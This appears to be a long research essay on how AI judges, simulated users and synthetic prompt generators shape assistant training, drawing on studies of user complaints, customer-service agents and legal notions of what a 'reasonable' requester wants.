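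*Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder test. It introduces MyScholarQA, a tool that infers a researcher's interests from a few papers, proposes ways to tailor a report on scientific literature, and then writes it. The team first tested the tool in the usual way, with synthetic users and AI judges, and it did very well. They then watched 21 real users work with it for 90 minutes each.

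The users were satisfied with 73% of what the system produced. The researchers sorted the other 27% by cause and found nine common kinds of fault that their automatic measures had missed. For instance, the system overstated what people knew, or suggested changes so narrow that the report would have left out material the user wanted. Overly narrow suggestions accounted for 44% of the complaints about suggestions.

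Balepur and colleagues then checked whether AI judges could catch these faults when told what to look for. Four judges received a definition of each fault, six worked examples and the same background the user had seen. For every output a user disliked, the test included two that the same user liked, so a judge that always answered "liked" would be right two-thirds of the time. None of the four did significantly better than that.

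The test was deliberately difficult, since one of the two liked outputs was the closest in style to the disliked one. A judge trained on many more examples might also pass it. But the result is strong evidence that a plausible set of criteria and a good general model aren't enough. The researchers also surveyed 31 recent papers on personalization and found that only two tested their systems on real end users. Seventeen used simulated conversations and AI judges, and ten of those checked whether the judges were reliable. The researchers point out that the "user" in such a test does not exist, so even a reliable judge may not reflect what people need.

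### Fixing what users complained about

Don-Yehiya and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether judges recognize what users want. They took answers that real users had complained about and had a model rewrite each one twice, once with access to the complaint and once without. An AI judge then compared the two rewrites. They gave it the conversation up to the original request but not the complaint, which put it in the same position as a judge scoring answers to a synthetic prompt.

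The researchers used 1,000 complaints from public collections of conversations. For a cleaner test, they also took 500 good answers to difficult questions, mostly about code and maths, and made four versions of each with planted errors. One type of error left out a crucial detail. For example, a database command to delete inactive users became a command to delete all users. A model wrote a short, casual complaint about each error.

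Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B did the rewriting. Gemini 3.1 Pro read the complaint and checked whether each rewrite had fixed the problem. Separately, it compared the rewrites without seeing the complaint. The right-hand columns of the table cover only cases where the rewrite that used the complaint fixed the problem and the other did not. Ties make up the remainder.

| Test and rewriting model | Fixed without complaint | Fixed with complaint | Cases where only the complaint led to a fix | Judge preferred the fixed answer | Judge preferred the unfixed answer |
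|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real complaints, Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% | 215 | 34% | 63% |
| Real complaints, Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% | 274 | 54% | 41% |
| Planted errors, Gemini 3 Flash | 86% | 96% | 205 | 55% | 39% |
| Planted errors, Qwen3-8B | 49% | 81% | 574 | 81% | 17% |

Complaints clearly helped the models fix problems. But when the larger model fixed a real user's problem only when given the complaint, the judge chose the answer that still had the problem nearly twice as often as the one that didn't. Training an assistant on those verdicts would teach it to ignore what users had objected to.

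The judge could detect errors when two answers were otherwise the same. It chose an original answer over a copy with a planted error at least 96% of the time. But the rewrites differed in many other ways. A model given no complaint focused more on tone and layout, while a model given one made more changes to the content. The researchers conclude that the judge gave too much weight to polish.

They also found that a model is worse at judging problems it can't fix alone. When Gemini 3 Flash judged Qwen3-8B's rewrites of the answers with planted errors, it chose the fixed answer 88% of the time when it could have fixed the error itself, and 72% of the time when it would have needed the complaint to do so. This is a particular problem for synthetic data, where similar models may write the request, answer it and judge the result.

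The 34% figure depends on Gemini 3.1 Pro being right about which answers were fixed. People who checked a sample agreed with it well on the planted errors, with a kappa of 0.81. On real complaints kappa was only 0.24, based on 63 cases, so some of the judge's apparent mistakes may have been reasonable choices. The researchers also tried, on a small scale, having people decide which rewrite was better, but found this too difficult because the answers were long and often required specialist knowledge.

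The 215 cases also exclude every problem that the model could fix by itself, so they don't show that the judge is wrong two-thirds of the time in general. The planted errors give firmer evidence of a milder form of the same weakness. The judge failed to choose the corrected answer in 45% of the planted-error cases where the larger model had needed the complaint.

Users' differing tastes are a weak explanation for the judge's disagreements with them, because the researchers had tried to remove complaints that were matters of taste. They used Gemini 3 Flash to keep only complaints that, if addressed, would improve the answer for anyone who asked the same question, which left 47.9% of them. If a user asked for a pasta recipe and then said it should be vegan, that complaint would be discarded. The instructions also give "Make it shorter" as an example of a complaint to discard. A person who reviewed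 165 of these decisions thought 86% were correct.

This filter is in effect a typical-requester test, since it checks whether a reasonable person who sent those words would want the change. The study therefore can't show how long a shortened email should be, but it does cover faults that almost any sender would object to, such as a missing meeting date. It also suggests that a model can apply something like the reasonable-requester standard once a user has pointed out the fault, but often fails to apply it before then. Developers could collect complaints that pass the filter and write them into the rubric for similar synthetic prompts.

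### Votes from 1.17 million answers

Researchers can learn which answers people prefer from what they do after reading them, without asking. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Too Good to Be Real?*, collected 1.17 million answers to about 26,000 questions on Zhihu, Quora and Reddit, where readers vote for answers they like. Answers to popular questions get more votes, so the researchers ranked each answer only against others to the same question and sorted them into four levels of popularity.

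They then had language models write answers aimed at each of the four levels, and scored real and AI-written answers for logic, emotion and expressiveness. A statistical model trained on the scores of AI-written answers closely predicted the intended level of other AI-written answers, with a correlation of 0.947. On real answers, the correlation was −0.073, and the model picked the most popular of four answers 25% of the time, no better than guessing. A model trained on real answers did much better on AI-written ones, with a correlation of 0.759.

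To make answers more popular, the language models consistently added claims, evidence and step-by-step reasoning, but this didn't match voting on the real sites. There, answers with emotion and memorable expression tended to get more votes, and answers with explicit reasoning tended to get slightly fewer. AI judges that ranked the real answers directly also did poorly, with average correlations ranging from −0.127 for ChatGPT to 0.182 for Claude.

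These votes come from readers, not from the people who asked. Someone asking about a tax form may need a careful answer that interests nobody else. Zhang and colleagues treat votes only as a sign of engagement, and their experiment with 100 annotators gives another reason to do so. When the annotators compared AI-written answers with real ones, they judged the AI-written answer more human only 7% of the time, but 60% of the time they chose it as the one they would like or endorse.

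So the models' preferences matched those annotators better than they matched the votes. The study shows that AI judges are poor at predicting what does well on these sites. It is much weaker evidence about whether the judges recognize a useful answer to a private request, where nobody is reading for entertainment.

The asker's own behavior is better evidence, but it also needs interpreting. In the search study by Chu and colleagues, satisfied users had slightly longer conversations than dissatisfied ones, averaging 3.15 replies against 2.62, perhaps because good answers encouraged them to ask more. Adding information about when users continued or stopped raised the accuracy of predictions based on outsiders' ratings from 65% to 70%. After a request to shorten an email, another message is more likely to be a correction, so a developer who treated longer conversations as a sign of satisfaction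 there would reward the wrong answers.

### Satisfied customers and failed tasks

A judge could predict satisfaction perfectly and still reward the wrong thing. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) studied AI customer service agents for a shop and an airline, with models playing the customers. Software then checked, mostly by looking at the resulting database, whether the agent had done what the customer needed, such as changing the right booking.

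Three people who didn't know the outcomes rated 150 of these conversations. They rated 40 as satisfactory (at least 5 out of 7), and the agent had failed in 23 of those. That is 57.5%, almost the same as the 57.3% failure rate in the whole sample, so a satisfactory rating didn't help predict whether the agent had succeeded. Ratings for clarity, respect and helpfulness were no better predictors.

The human ratings had no connection with success, but two AI judges reproduced them closely. The judges' correlations with the human ratings were 0.85 and 0.83, and the human raters' correlation with one another was 0.85. By the usual test, the judges were as good as people.

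A judge was better at recognizing successful conversations when it had better evidence. One version saw only the conversation, without the customer's goal or the agent's actions, and rated how it would have felt to the customer. Given one successful and one failed conversation, it scored the successful one higher about 49% of the time, no better than chance. Another version saw the goal and everything the agent had done, and was told to prioritize resolving the task and following company policy. It scored the successful conversation higher 73% of the time. Of the conversations it accepted, 20% had failed, compared with 40% of all conversations.

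The better-informed judge also ranked whole agents well, with a correlation of 0.94 between its ranking and their actual success. But the agents varied widely in ability, and when two had nearly equal success rates, the judge favored the worse one 31% of the time. Training depends on close comparisons like these, because the answers to a prompt often come from the same model. Judges also favored agents from their own model family. Claude Opus 4.8's scores favored Claude agents over other agents by about 0.75 points out of 7 more than GPT-5.5's scores did.

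The study's weak point is that its raters only read conversations in which a model played the customer, so they had no stake in the outcome. A real customer who is told that a booking has changed will eventually find out if it hasn't. The 57.5% figure also comes from only 40 conversations. But in a separate set of maths tutoring sessions, 12 of the 31 that people rated at least 8 out of 10 had ended in a wrong answer.

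The choice of requester may also affect satisfaction scores. Anxious and skeptical simulated customers got what they needed equally often, but the AI's satisfaction scores for the two groups differed by 1.2 points out of 7. A developer who trains on predicted satisfaction may therefore reward an assistant partly for the mood that the prompt generator gave the customers.

### Testing a judge before it scores synthetic prompts

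Synthetic prompts don't come from real users, so developers can only test the judge on real requests and assume it works about as well on synthetic ones. The findings depend on what they compare the judge's preferences with.

| Compared with | What good agreement would show | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Outside raters | The judge reads requests as bystanders do | Bystanders may misjudge what the asker wanted |
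| The person who asked | The judge can tell what askers like from the request alone | Askers may like answers that don't help them |
| The asker's later behavior | The judge can tell which answers people use | People also use or abandon answers for other reasons |
| Success at the task | The judge can tell which answers work | Many requests have no outcome that anyone can check |

For tasks with a checkable outcome, such as changing a booking, the best test of an AI judge is whether its verdict matches the actual outcome, and the judge should see the evidence of that outcome. For requests like "Make this email shorter", the best test is whether the judge prefers the same answer as the asker when each chooses between two. The asker knows things about the email and its recipient that no one else does, and a choice isn't affected by some people rating more generously than others. For these requests,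 the judge should see only the two answers and what the assistant saw when it wrote them, because a synthetic prompt has no later messages from the asker.

The test also has to suit the training target. If 550 out of 1,000 askers choose the light trim over the three-sentence version, a judge that always picks the trim is good enough for a single-requester target but not for a distributional one. A developer who reported only that the judge "agreed with 55% of users" would miss that it suits one target and not the other.

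Finding out what the majority wants can take hundreds of people when opinion is closely split. If the true split is 55 to 45, a sample of 100 has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points and could easily show a majority for the less popular version. Reducing the margin to 5 points takes nearly 400 people. Few products receive the same request about the same email 400 times, so developers would have to group similar requests and decide what counts as similar.

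They would also have to check that the synthetic prompts resemble the requests in the test. A judge may do well on the short, careless messages that people type and badly on the tidy, detailed ones that a model tends to write, or the reverse. Its score on real requests applies to synthetic prompts only to the extent that the simulated users ask for the same things as real users, in the same words and circumstances.

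## What prompt generators assume about who is asking

A prompt generator helps define the typical requester, even if nobody intends it to. Training raises an assistant's average reward over the prompts it sees, so requests of a kind that makes up half the prompts have about half the influence on the result. If the generator produces mostly coding questions, the assistant learns mainly to serve programmers.

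### How the mix of prompts picks a winner

Suppose a developer has to choose between two versions of an assistant. Model A scores 0.9 on coding and 0.5 on personal advice, while model B scores 0.7 and 0.8. If c is the share of coding prompts, each model's average is:

average reward = c × coding score + (1 − c) × advice score

A wins by 0.86 to 0.71 when 90% of the prompts are about coding, but B wins by 0.76 to 0.66 when 40% are, and the winner changes at 60%. The judge gives the same scores in both cases and may be right about every answer, so a better judge wouldn't help. Training involves a similar choice whenever a habit, such as answering at length, helps with some requests and hurts with others, although it doesn't compare two finished models.

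A developer who knows what real users ask for can correct the mix by giving each prompt a weight:

weight = share of real requests / share of synthetic prompts

If coding makes up 90% of the synthetic prompts but only 40% of real requests, each coding prompt gets a weight of 0.4 / 0.9, or about 0.44, and each advice prompt gets 0.6 / 0.1, or 6. The weighted averages are then 0.66 for A and 0.76 for B, as they should be. But out of 1,000 prompts, the 100 about advice now carry 60% of the weight, which makes the averages about as noisy as if the developer had only 265 equally weighted prompts. Any oddity in those 100 prompts also affects the averages much more.

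Reweighting can't restore requests that the generator never wrote. If one real user in ten wants help understanding a letter from a landlord and no synthetic prompt covers this, the formula divides by zero because there are no prompts to weight. A style of request can also be missing within a category. A developer can count every advice prompt six times, but if they are all polite, complete paragraphs, the assistant still gets no practice with messages like "he hasnt texted back what do i do".

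The weights also depend on knowing what real users ask, though a rough count of topics is enough for this purpose.

### The requester behind each method

Early methods of generating prompts are still useful for seeing how assumptions get in. Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, started with 175 tasks that they and their labmates had written. They repeatedly showed GPT-3 eight tasks, usually six by people and two of its own, and had it write more. GPT-3 then supplied any text that a task needed, along with an answer. The researchers dropped instructions worded too much like existing ones, and those containing words such as "image" or "graph", which suggested tasks the model couldn't do. This left 52,445 instructions. One of the researchers checked a sample of 200 and found that 92% described a valid task, though only 58% of the answers were acceptable.

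The implied requester is someone who sets short exercises in a university language lab. Over a fifth of the instructions ask the model to classify something, and when a task comes with text to work on, the text averages 13 words, so a 200-word email would be unusual. The similarity filter also discards information about how common a request is. Thousands of people may ask for a shorter email every day, but after filtering, that request counts about as much as one hardly anybody makes.

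Evol-Instruct, the method introduced in *WizardLM* (2023), makes existing prompts harder. ChatGPT rewrote 52,000 prompts over four rounds, for example by adding a constraint or requiring more steps of reasoning, and sometimes wrote a new, rarer prompt instead. A rewrite that added a constraint could add only 10 to 20 words. "Make this email shorter" might become "Make this email shorter, to no more than 50 words, but keep the meeting date and the apology". That single rewrite removes most of the ambiguity that the assistant needs to practice on. The method also rejects a rewritten prompt if ChatGPT's reply is short and contains "sorry", which can remove requests that the assistant ought to decline or admit it can't fulfill.

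The implied requester in *WizardLM* is an examiner. The paper treats people's tendency to write mostly easy or moderately hard prompts as a shortcoming, but that tendency is useful evidence for a developer who wants to know what the typical requester is like. Training on harder prompts did produce a better model, however. Human raters compared it with Vicuna, which was trained on the same number of user-shared conversations. The new model's win rate was 12.4 points higher than Vicuna's on the project's own test and 3.8 points higher on Vicuna's test. Unrealistic prompts can still teach useful skills, especially for tasks with right answers.

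*Magpie* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) produced 4 million prompts without any starting tasks. A chat model normally receives a marker that opens the user's turn, followed by the user's message. The researchers sent Llama 3 only the marker. Because a language model continues whatever text it gets, Llama 3 wrote a message like one a user might send. The researchers then sent this message back to the model and recorded its reply. To make preference pairs, they collected several replies to the same message and used a reward model to pick the best and worst.

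Here, the implied requester comes from Meta's private data for training Llama 3 as an assistant. More than half of the prompts in one of the two collections are requests for information, and creative writing is the next most common category. Xu and colleagues say that this resembles what people ask for, though they used a Llama 3 model to categorize the prompts. Models trained on these prompts did well on WildBench, whose questions come from real users, so the mix can't have been very different from what real users ask for.

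A fourth method starts with a description of the requester. Persona Hub, from Tencent AI Lab, contains a billion short descriptions of people, which *Polypersona* (2025) says the lab drew from web data. A developer picks one and has a model write a request that such a person might make. This adds variety, but the list doesn't record who uses an assistant. If the developer generates one prompt per persona, a retired beekeeper counts as much in the data as a student who asks 40 questions a week.

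Collections of personas keep growing. *Demand-Side Measurement for Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) compares three public collections, each with between 200,000 and just over a million personas, and only one includes search queries that its personas might type. *MatrAIx* (2026) describes 8.3 billion synthetic personas, roughly one for every person alive. In 400 controlled trials, agents playing its personas correctly showed or held back an assigned behavior 91.5% of the time. The trials tested whether agents follow their instructions and did not check whether the personas resemble real people. *DeepPersona* (2025) says that synthetic personas are often shallow, and *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025) says that reliably generating personas to match a particular population is still an unsolved problem.

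Recent pipelines, such as those for Olmo 3 and Nemotron 3 Ultra, combine these methods with real messages. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) reports that most research on training assistants with simulated users still relies on a model instructed to play the user. Such simulations involve assumptions about how the requester reacts to an answer as well as what they ask for.

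### How simulated users differ from real ones

When Airbnb built a search feature for ordinary language, it had to guess what people would type because nobody had used it yet. *CASTLE* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company gave people imaginary trips and asked what they would search for. A model then wrote synthetic searches using about 500 of their answers as examples. Real searches later tended to be shorter than the survey answers. 35% had only one or two words, compared with 16% in the survey, and 10% had nine or more, compared with 28%.

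So people also write differently when they don't need the answer. The survey answers still helped a lot. Airbnb's method scored 1.01 on a measure of the difference between synthetic and real searches, where zero means no difference, while the best alternative scored 9.33. A generator without the examples wrote searches that were nearly all about six words long.

Conversations give a model more chances to behave unlike a person. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared how 451 people and 31 simulators played customers of an airline or a shop in the same 165 tasks. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) compared messages written by simulators with real ones from public chat collections. The table gives both papers' results for GPT-4o as the simulated user.

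| Measure | Real people | GPT-4o | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages that are short | 29.0% | 1.0% | Zhou and colleagues |
| Messages that are polite | 15.3% | 49.0% | Zhou and colleagues |
| Messages that express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% | Zhou and colleagues |
| Variety of wording in opening messages | 94.0% | 74.4% | Naous and colleagues |
| An AI detector's average confidence that a person wrote the message | 90.2% | 3.3% | Naous and colleagues |

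The differences continue after the first message. Simulated customers tended to give their name, email address and order number all at once, while real people often left details out until the agent asked. When something went wrong, GPT-4o, playing the customer, was more likely to politely try another approach, while people were more likely to blame the agent. GPT-4o also rarely recognized when a conversation should end. In another test, the assistant said it wasn't sure and asked the simulated user to answer the user's own question. GPT-4o answered about 61% of the time, as if it were the assistant.

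These habits make the assistant's job easier. In the customer-service tasks, the assistant succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. The people in this study were paid to follow a script, so customers with real bookings to change might be even harder to serve.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models are somewhat better at playing users. In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) tested 24 simulators on 5,000 real conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing. They gave each simulator the real user's goal and had it hold its own conversation. A model then described how each real or simulated user behaved, such as how they made requests and reacted to answers. The researchers sorted these descriptions into 500 groups and compared how often real and simulated users fell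 into each one.

| Compared with real users | Difference in coding | Difference in writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users with similar goals | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| UserLM-8b, trained on real users' messages | 0.349 | 0.411 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.427 | 0.613 |

Writing, which includes requests like "Make this email shorter", had the larger gap for every simulator. In coding, Mehri and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely imitated terse, businesslike people and too often produced greetings, thanks and enthusiasm. Reweighting could reduce the excess thanks, but if the generator writes no terse users, only new prompts can supply them.

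Naous and colleagues concluded that better assistants make worse user simulators, because smaller models sometimes did better than larger ones in their tests. The newer results support a weaker claim. The strongest general models now come closest to real users in coding, but larger models aren't consistently better and the gap remains wide.

Naous and colleagues' solution was to train UserLM-8b to write the user's side of 343,951 real conversations. Its opening messages were as varied as people's, and the AI detector gave them an average score of 80%. When it replaced GPT-4o as the user in maths and coding tasks, the assistant's score fell from 74.6% to 57.4%. Realism probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because UserLM-8b disclosed about 76% of the information in the task, compared with about 85% for GPT-4o, and often added demands that weren't in the task.

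It also did poorly at playing a customer. Zhou and colleagues scored its overall realism at 62 out of 100, against 76 for the best simulator and 93 for people. It sometimes began by introducing itself as the customer-service agent. A model trained on one group of users can simulate people with a different task poorly.

### Giving the generator a persona and a goal

The strongest fix is to decide who is asking, and why, before writing the prompt. The generator then writes the request in character, and the AI judge receives both the persona and the goal. If the sender of "Make this email shorter" is a manager who wants one line for a team chat, the judge can confidently mark a light trim as wrong.

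Under contract law's "reason to know" test, the judge can't reach that verdict from a single reply, but can sometimes reach it after a longer conversation. The assistant can ask about length or offer a draft, and the simulated manager can answer "one line, please". By the end, the judge can reasonably expect the assistant to have found out what length the manager wants.

Suh and colleagues tested a version of this repair. They gave simulated users goals that a model had summarized from real WildChat conversations. A small assistant talked with these users for up to five turns without seeing the goal, and two AI judges that could see it scored the whole conversation. The researchers repeated the training with different simulators but the same judges and scoring rules. They then compared each trained assistant with the original, using AI judges on WildBench and, for the assistants trained with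 two of the simulators, a study with 283 people.

| Simulated user during training | Wins on WildBench | Wins with real people |
|---|---|---|
| Model playing a user | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| Model continuing from a real opening message | 59.9% | Not tested |
| Model playing a user with a persona | 61.3% | Not tested |
| Model trained on real users' messages | 68.4% | 58.1% |

In tests with real people, training with the simplest simulator made no detectable difference, even though the goals came from real users and the judges could see them, so the problem must lie largely in how the simulated users behaved. Adding personas, such as an impatient user who expects fast answers, helped on WildBench but closed less than half of the gap to the simulator trained on real messages. A generator that also invented the goals could get those wrong too.

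The choice of simulator mattered most for open-ended tasks. Compared with the simplest simulator, the one trained on real messages raised the share of requirements the assistant met by 12.9 percentage points in creative writing and 10.2 in editing. The difference in maths and coding was too small to be sure of. Shortening an email is an editing task, so it is among the requests where a realistic simulator matters most.

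Suh and colleagues also show how a developer could miss the problem by testing an assistant only on the kind of user it trained with. When the simplest simulator played the user, the assistant trained with it scored 88.5 out of 100, and the assistant trained with the more realistic simulator scored 88.7. When the more realistic simulator played the user, they scored 72.9 and 82.5 respectively, a gap of nearly ten points.

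These assistants had only 3 billion parameters, and the people in the study chose their writing tasks from a list, so the percentages may not carry over to leading models. But using a larger model to play the user with a persona brought no clear improvement, while enlarging the simulator trained on real messages raised its assistant's WildBench win rate to 75%. Better instructions may not be enough either. Zhou and colleagues wrote a persona prompt based on their findings and tried it with GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks. Some of the model's habits became more human, but its overall realism score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

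In *FSPO*, Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025) invented the people as well as the questions, and still got good results with real people. For their broadest test, they generated 1,500 personas from combinations of age, region and gender. Models wrote questions and answered them from several viewpoints, and an AI judge that saw the persona picked the answer that person would prefer.

Many personas were too vague for this. If a persona didn't specify a diet, the judge might choose vegan recipes in one comparison and a steakhouse in the next. The researchers had a model pick an answer at random in such cases and add a detail to the persona that would justify it. These added preferences were arbitrary, but they made the judge's verdicts much more consistent. When asked repeatedly, the judge had been about as uncertain as a 66 to 34 split, and the added details reduced that to about 97 to 3.

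Singh and colleagues used this data to train a model to infer what a person likes from a few of their choices. They then tested it on 50 real people, who first chose between pairs of answers to give the model examples of their preferences. On new questions, the participants preferred its answers to the original model's 68% of the time, and to those of a model trained to imitate answers from the synthetic data 72% of the time.

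This is good evidence that training on invented people can help a model with real ones. It doesn't show that the invented people had realistic tastes, because the model learned each participant's tastes from the participant. Some of the gain may also have been general improvement. IPO, a standard way of training on preferences, beat the original model 72% of the time with synthetic users, but Singh and colleagues didn't include it in the human test.

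Knowing a requester's preferences can greatly improve a model's choices. In *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making*, Hyk and Saisubramanian (2026) tested models on requests that several actions could satisfy, though only one matched the user's preferences. On one set of requests, models chose the preferred action 50% of the time with no information about the user, and 83% of the time with rules drawn from a short conversation about preferences. Someone who types "Make this email shorter" into a new chat has given the assistant no such information, so it still needs a default assumption about what that person wants.

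Giving an invented sender a persona and a goal doesn't by itself establish how the assistant should interpret an ambiguous request by default. If many invented senders make the same four-word request about an email but have different goals, the assistant is trained toward the distribution of those goals, and the generator determines how many senders want each version of the email. Developers can improve on this by taking the goals and their frequencies from real conversations.

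### When one model writes, answers and judges

Many pipelines use the same model for more than one task. In Evol-Instruct, ChatGPT rewrote the prompts, answered them, and judged whether each rewrite added anything to the original. This saves money and effort but creates two problems that developers need to tell apart.

An AI judge may show self-preference, a tendency to favor answers from its own model or a related one. Wei and colleagues cite earlier research that found this bias when the judge and the model it judged shared an architecture. The customer-service study *GAUGE* found a similar bias in 2026 models. In training, a judge with this bias would reward the assistant for sounding like the judge, whatever the requester wanted.

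The other problem is that the model and the judge can misread a request in the same way, even if the judge doesn't favor its own style. Suppose a model misreads 200 out of 1,000 requests. A judge that independently misreads requests at the same rate would misread only about 40 of those 200 and could catch the other 160. If the same model is the judge and reads every request the same way both times, it will approve all 200 mistakes. If the model also writes the prompts, it may leave out the requests that would expose its misreadings.

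Using models from different companies helps only if they make different mistakes. Mehri and colleagues compared their 24 simulators and found that many behaved alike, especially those from the same family. In coding, mixing Gemini 3.1 Pro with GPT-5.4 reduced the difference from real users' behavior only slightly, from 0.246 to 0.226. Adding UserLM-8b to GPT-5.4 helped more in writing, reducing the difference from 0.479 to 0.401, presumably because UserLM-8b was trained on people's messages.

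Airbnb produced its main training labels without a judge. It took two homes from the same search, one that a guest had booked or shown interest in and one that had drawn less interest, and had a model write a new search that the first home would match better. The correct answer was therefore fixed before the model wrote the search, and human annotators agreed with the labels 91% to 93% of the time. Airbnb did use an AI judge for testing, but made it list the features of each home that matched the search before choosing. A judge scoring shortened emails could likewise first check whether each draft keeps the date and the request. That would limit the influence of style, but it wouldn't determine how long the email should be.

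Developers can locate the problem by changing one role at a time. If they replace only the judge and the ranking of the answers changes, at least one of the judges' rankings is affected by its own preferences or misreadings. If they replace only the generator, as Suh and colleagues did with their simulated users, and real people prefer the resulting assistant, the old generator's prompts did not represent the right requesters.

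## Whose idea of "reasonable" the judge applies

Even with realistic prompts, an AI judge told to serve a reasonable requester has to decide what "reasonable" means. People use the word to mean something between usual and best, and they tend to overestimate how many others agree with them. The judge learns the word from some people's writing and gets its instructions from others, so developers need to know whose standard it is applying.

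### Between the average and the ideal

In *How People Judge What Is Reasonable*, Tobia (2018) asked 217 people about 13 amounts that matter in law, such as how long a defendant waits for a criminal trial. One group estimated the average amount and another gave the ideal amount. A third gave the reasonable amount, and a fourth gave the legally reasonable amount after reading about how juries use the word "reasonable". For the trial, the mean answers were 17 weeks for the average wait, 7 for the ideal wait and 10 for the legally reasonable wait. The legally reasonable amount fell between the average and the ideal on 11 of the 13 questions. Two experiments on everyday amounts, such as hours of television watched a day, found the same pattern on 17 of 20 questions in one and 18 of 20 in the other.

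The ideal counted for more than the average when people judged what was legally reasonable. Tobia's fitted weights amount roughly to this rule:

reasonable amount ≈ average^0.36 × ideal^0.65

For the trial, 17^0.36 × 7^0.65 comes to about 10 weeks.

Suppose people who shorten a 200-word email usually cut it to 160 words but think 50 would be ideal. A judge that goes by what is usual will reward 160 words, and one that goes by the ideal will reward 50. If people judged emails as they judged these legal amounts, they would call about 80 words reasonable. Three developers could therefore all write "reasonable" in their instructions and train assistants that shorten the same email by very different amounts.

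The difference matters more when the usual and the ideal conflict. Someone who types "Make this email to my landlord angrier" almost certainly wants an angrier email, though many people would say the ideal email stays calm. A judge that blends the two will reward a milder email than the sender asked for. Tobia's participants judged amounts, not intentions, so they may not blend the two when they interpret a request. Still, a developer who wants to know what senders mean would do better to ask the judge what most people who send these words want, and to put any view of what they should want in a separate rule.

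People's training can change which standard they apply. *The Nature of Reasonableness* (Tobia, Hannikainen and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot by Christopher Jaeger, whose negligence study Arbel later repeated with AI models. Jaeger ran the pilot on a small class of law and economics students, and nearly all of them considered only whether a precaution was worth its cost, which made no clear difference to ordinary participants' judgments. In a separate survey of more than 600 American law professors, 84% thought custom should help determine what is reasonable, 70% thought what is good should, and only 40% thought efficiency should.

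Tobia and colleagues also asked 2,351 people in ten countries 33 of the questions about amounts. In nine of the countries, the median reasonable amount fell between the average and the ideal, or equaled one of them, for at least 85% of the questions. In India it did so for only 30%, no more than chance would produce. Some Indian answers were odd in other ways, such as an ideal share of bullied schoolchildren that was higher than the average share, so some participants may have misunderstood the task. The median reasonable amount fell strictly between the two for more than half of the questions in every country except India and Lithuania, which narrowly missed.

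The amounts themselves varied widely.

| Question | Sample | Average | Reasonable | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of notice from a landlord | Germany | 36 | 48 | 55 |
| Hours of notice from a landlord | United States | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Loud events a year at a field near homes | Italy | 30 | 20 | 12 |
| Loud events a year at a field near homes | United States | 12 | 10 | 6 |
| Weeks before a criminal trial | Germany | 20 | 6 | 4 |
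| Weeks before a criminal trial | Lithuania | 5 | 4 | 3 |

Tobia and colleagues warn against reading these as national differences, because they recruited people differently in each country and some questions changed in translation. But the results suggest that people in different places can combine the average and the ideal similarly and still arrive at different amounts. The AI models that Patel and colleagues tested almost always gave 24 hours as reasonable notice, which matches the American sample and is half the German figure. That may have been a good answer to the question they received, but a model that used 24 hours to score advice to a tenant in Munich would be applying an American default.

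### The reasonable person and the judge

Lawyers have argued for decades about whose standard the reasonable person represents. Jewel (2019) describes the traditional "reasonable man" as a male, a stern father and a judge. Moran's *The Reasonable Person* (2010) describes a similar complaint from egalitarian critics that the standard often brings discriminatory views into the law. A judge has to imagine the reasonable person, and to do so must rely on some idea of normal behavior. Moran's earlier book, *Rethinking the Reasonable Person* (2003), examines the criticism that such ideas are in dispute.

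One response was to change the imagined person. In *Ellison v. Brady* (1991), the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit assessed a woman's claim of sexual harassment at work from the viewpoint of a reasonable woman, because it thought a supposedly neutral standard tended to favor men's views. Martha Chamallas, in the same symposium as Moran, notes that the idea gained little acceptance in accident and injury law. One objection is that the reasonable woman standard assumes women share one view, which replaces one stereotype with another. An AI judge told to imagine "a reasonable elderly user" could make the same mistake.

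Lu-in Wang, another contributor to the symposium, argues that a person's race or gender matters in a negotiation partly because it changes how others treat them, and so changes their situation, even if they reason like anyone else. For a synthetic prompt, the developer could therefore do better by describing the sender's situation instead of their group. A judge can learn more about how an email should sound from "The recipient can evict the sender" than from the sender's age or sex.

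Moran also defends the standard. Courts brought the reasonable person into areas of public law where equality was a particular concern, and Moran argues that they did so to correct the limits of a judge's own viewpoint. According to Scottish Legal News' *Reasoning on the ‘reasonable person’*, the legal scholar Valentin Jeutner makes a similar point in a book about the concept. He thinks the most important thing about the reasonable person is that it "is not you". On this view, the standard is useful because it makes judges consider how somebody else would see the case, although people find it hard to tell how far others' views differ from their own.

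### How many people agree with me?

False consensus bias is the tendency to overestimate how many others share one's view. Solan, Rosenblatt and Osherson (2008) tested for it in *False Consensus Bias in Contract Interpretation*, using insurance disputes of a kind that had divided real courts. In one story, workers fall ill after breathing contaminated sand, and the question is whether "pollution" caused the harm. In the other, blasting at a ski resort damages a nearby house, and the question is whether "earth movement" caused the damage.

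The researchers surveyed 120 people waiting at a park concession stand and 64 state and federal judges. Each person read one story, answered yes, no or "can't decide", and then estimated how many out of 100 people would give the same answer. The judges made this estimate for both other judges and laypeople.

| Question and answer | Laypeople who gave it | Their estimate | Court judges who gave it | Their estimate for other judges |
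|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pollution: yes | 45% | 61% | 12% | 70% |
| Pollution: no | 42% | 63% | 61% | 69% |
| Pollution: can't decide | 13% | 38% | 27% | 77% |
| Earth movement: yes | 40% | 67% | 23% | 71% |
| Earth movement: no | 40% | 63% | 71% | 73% |
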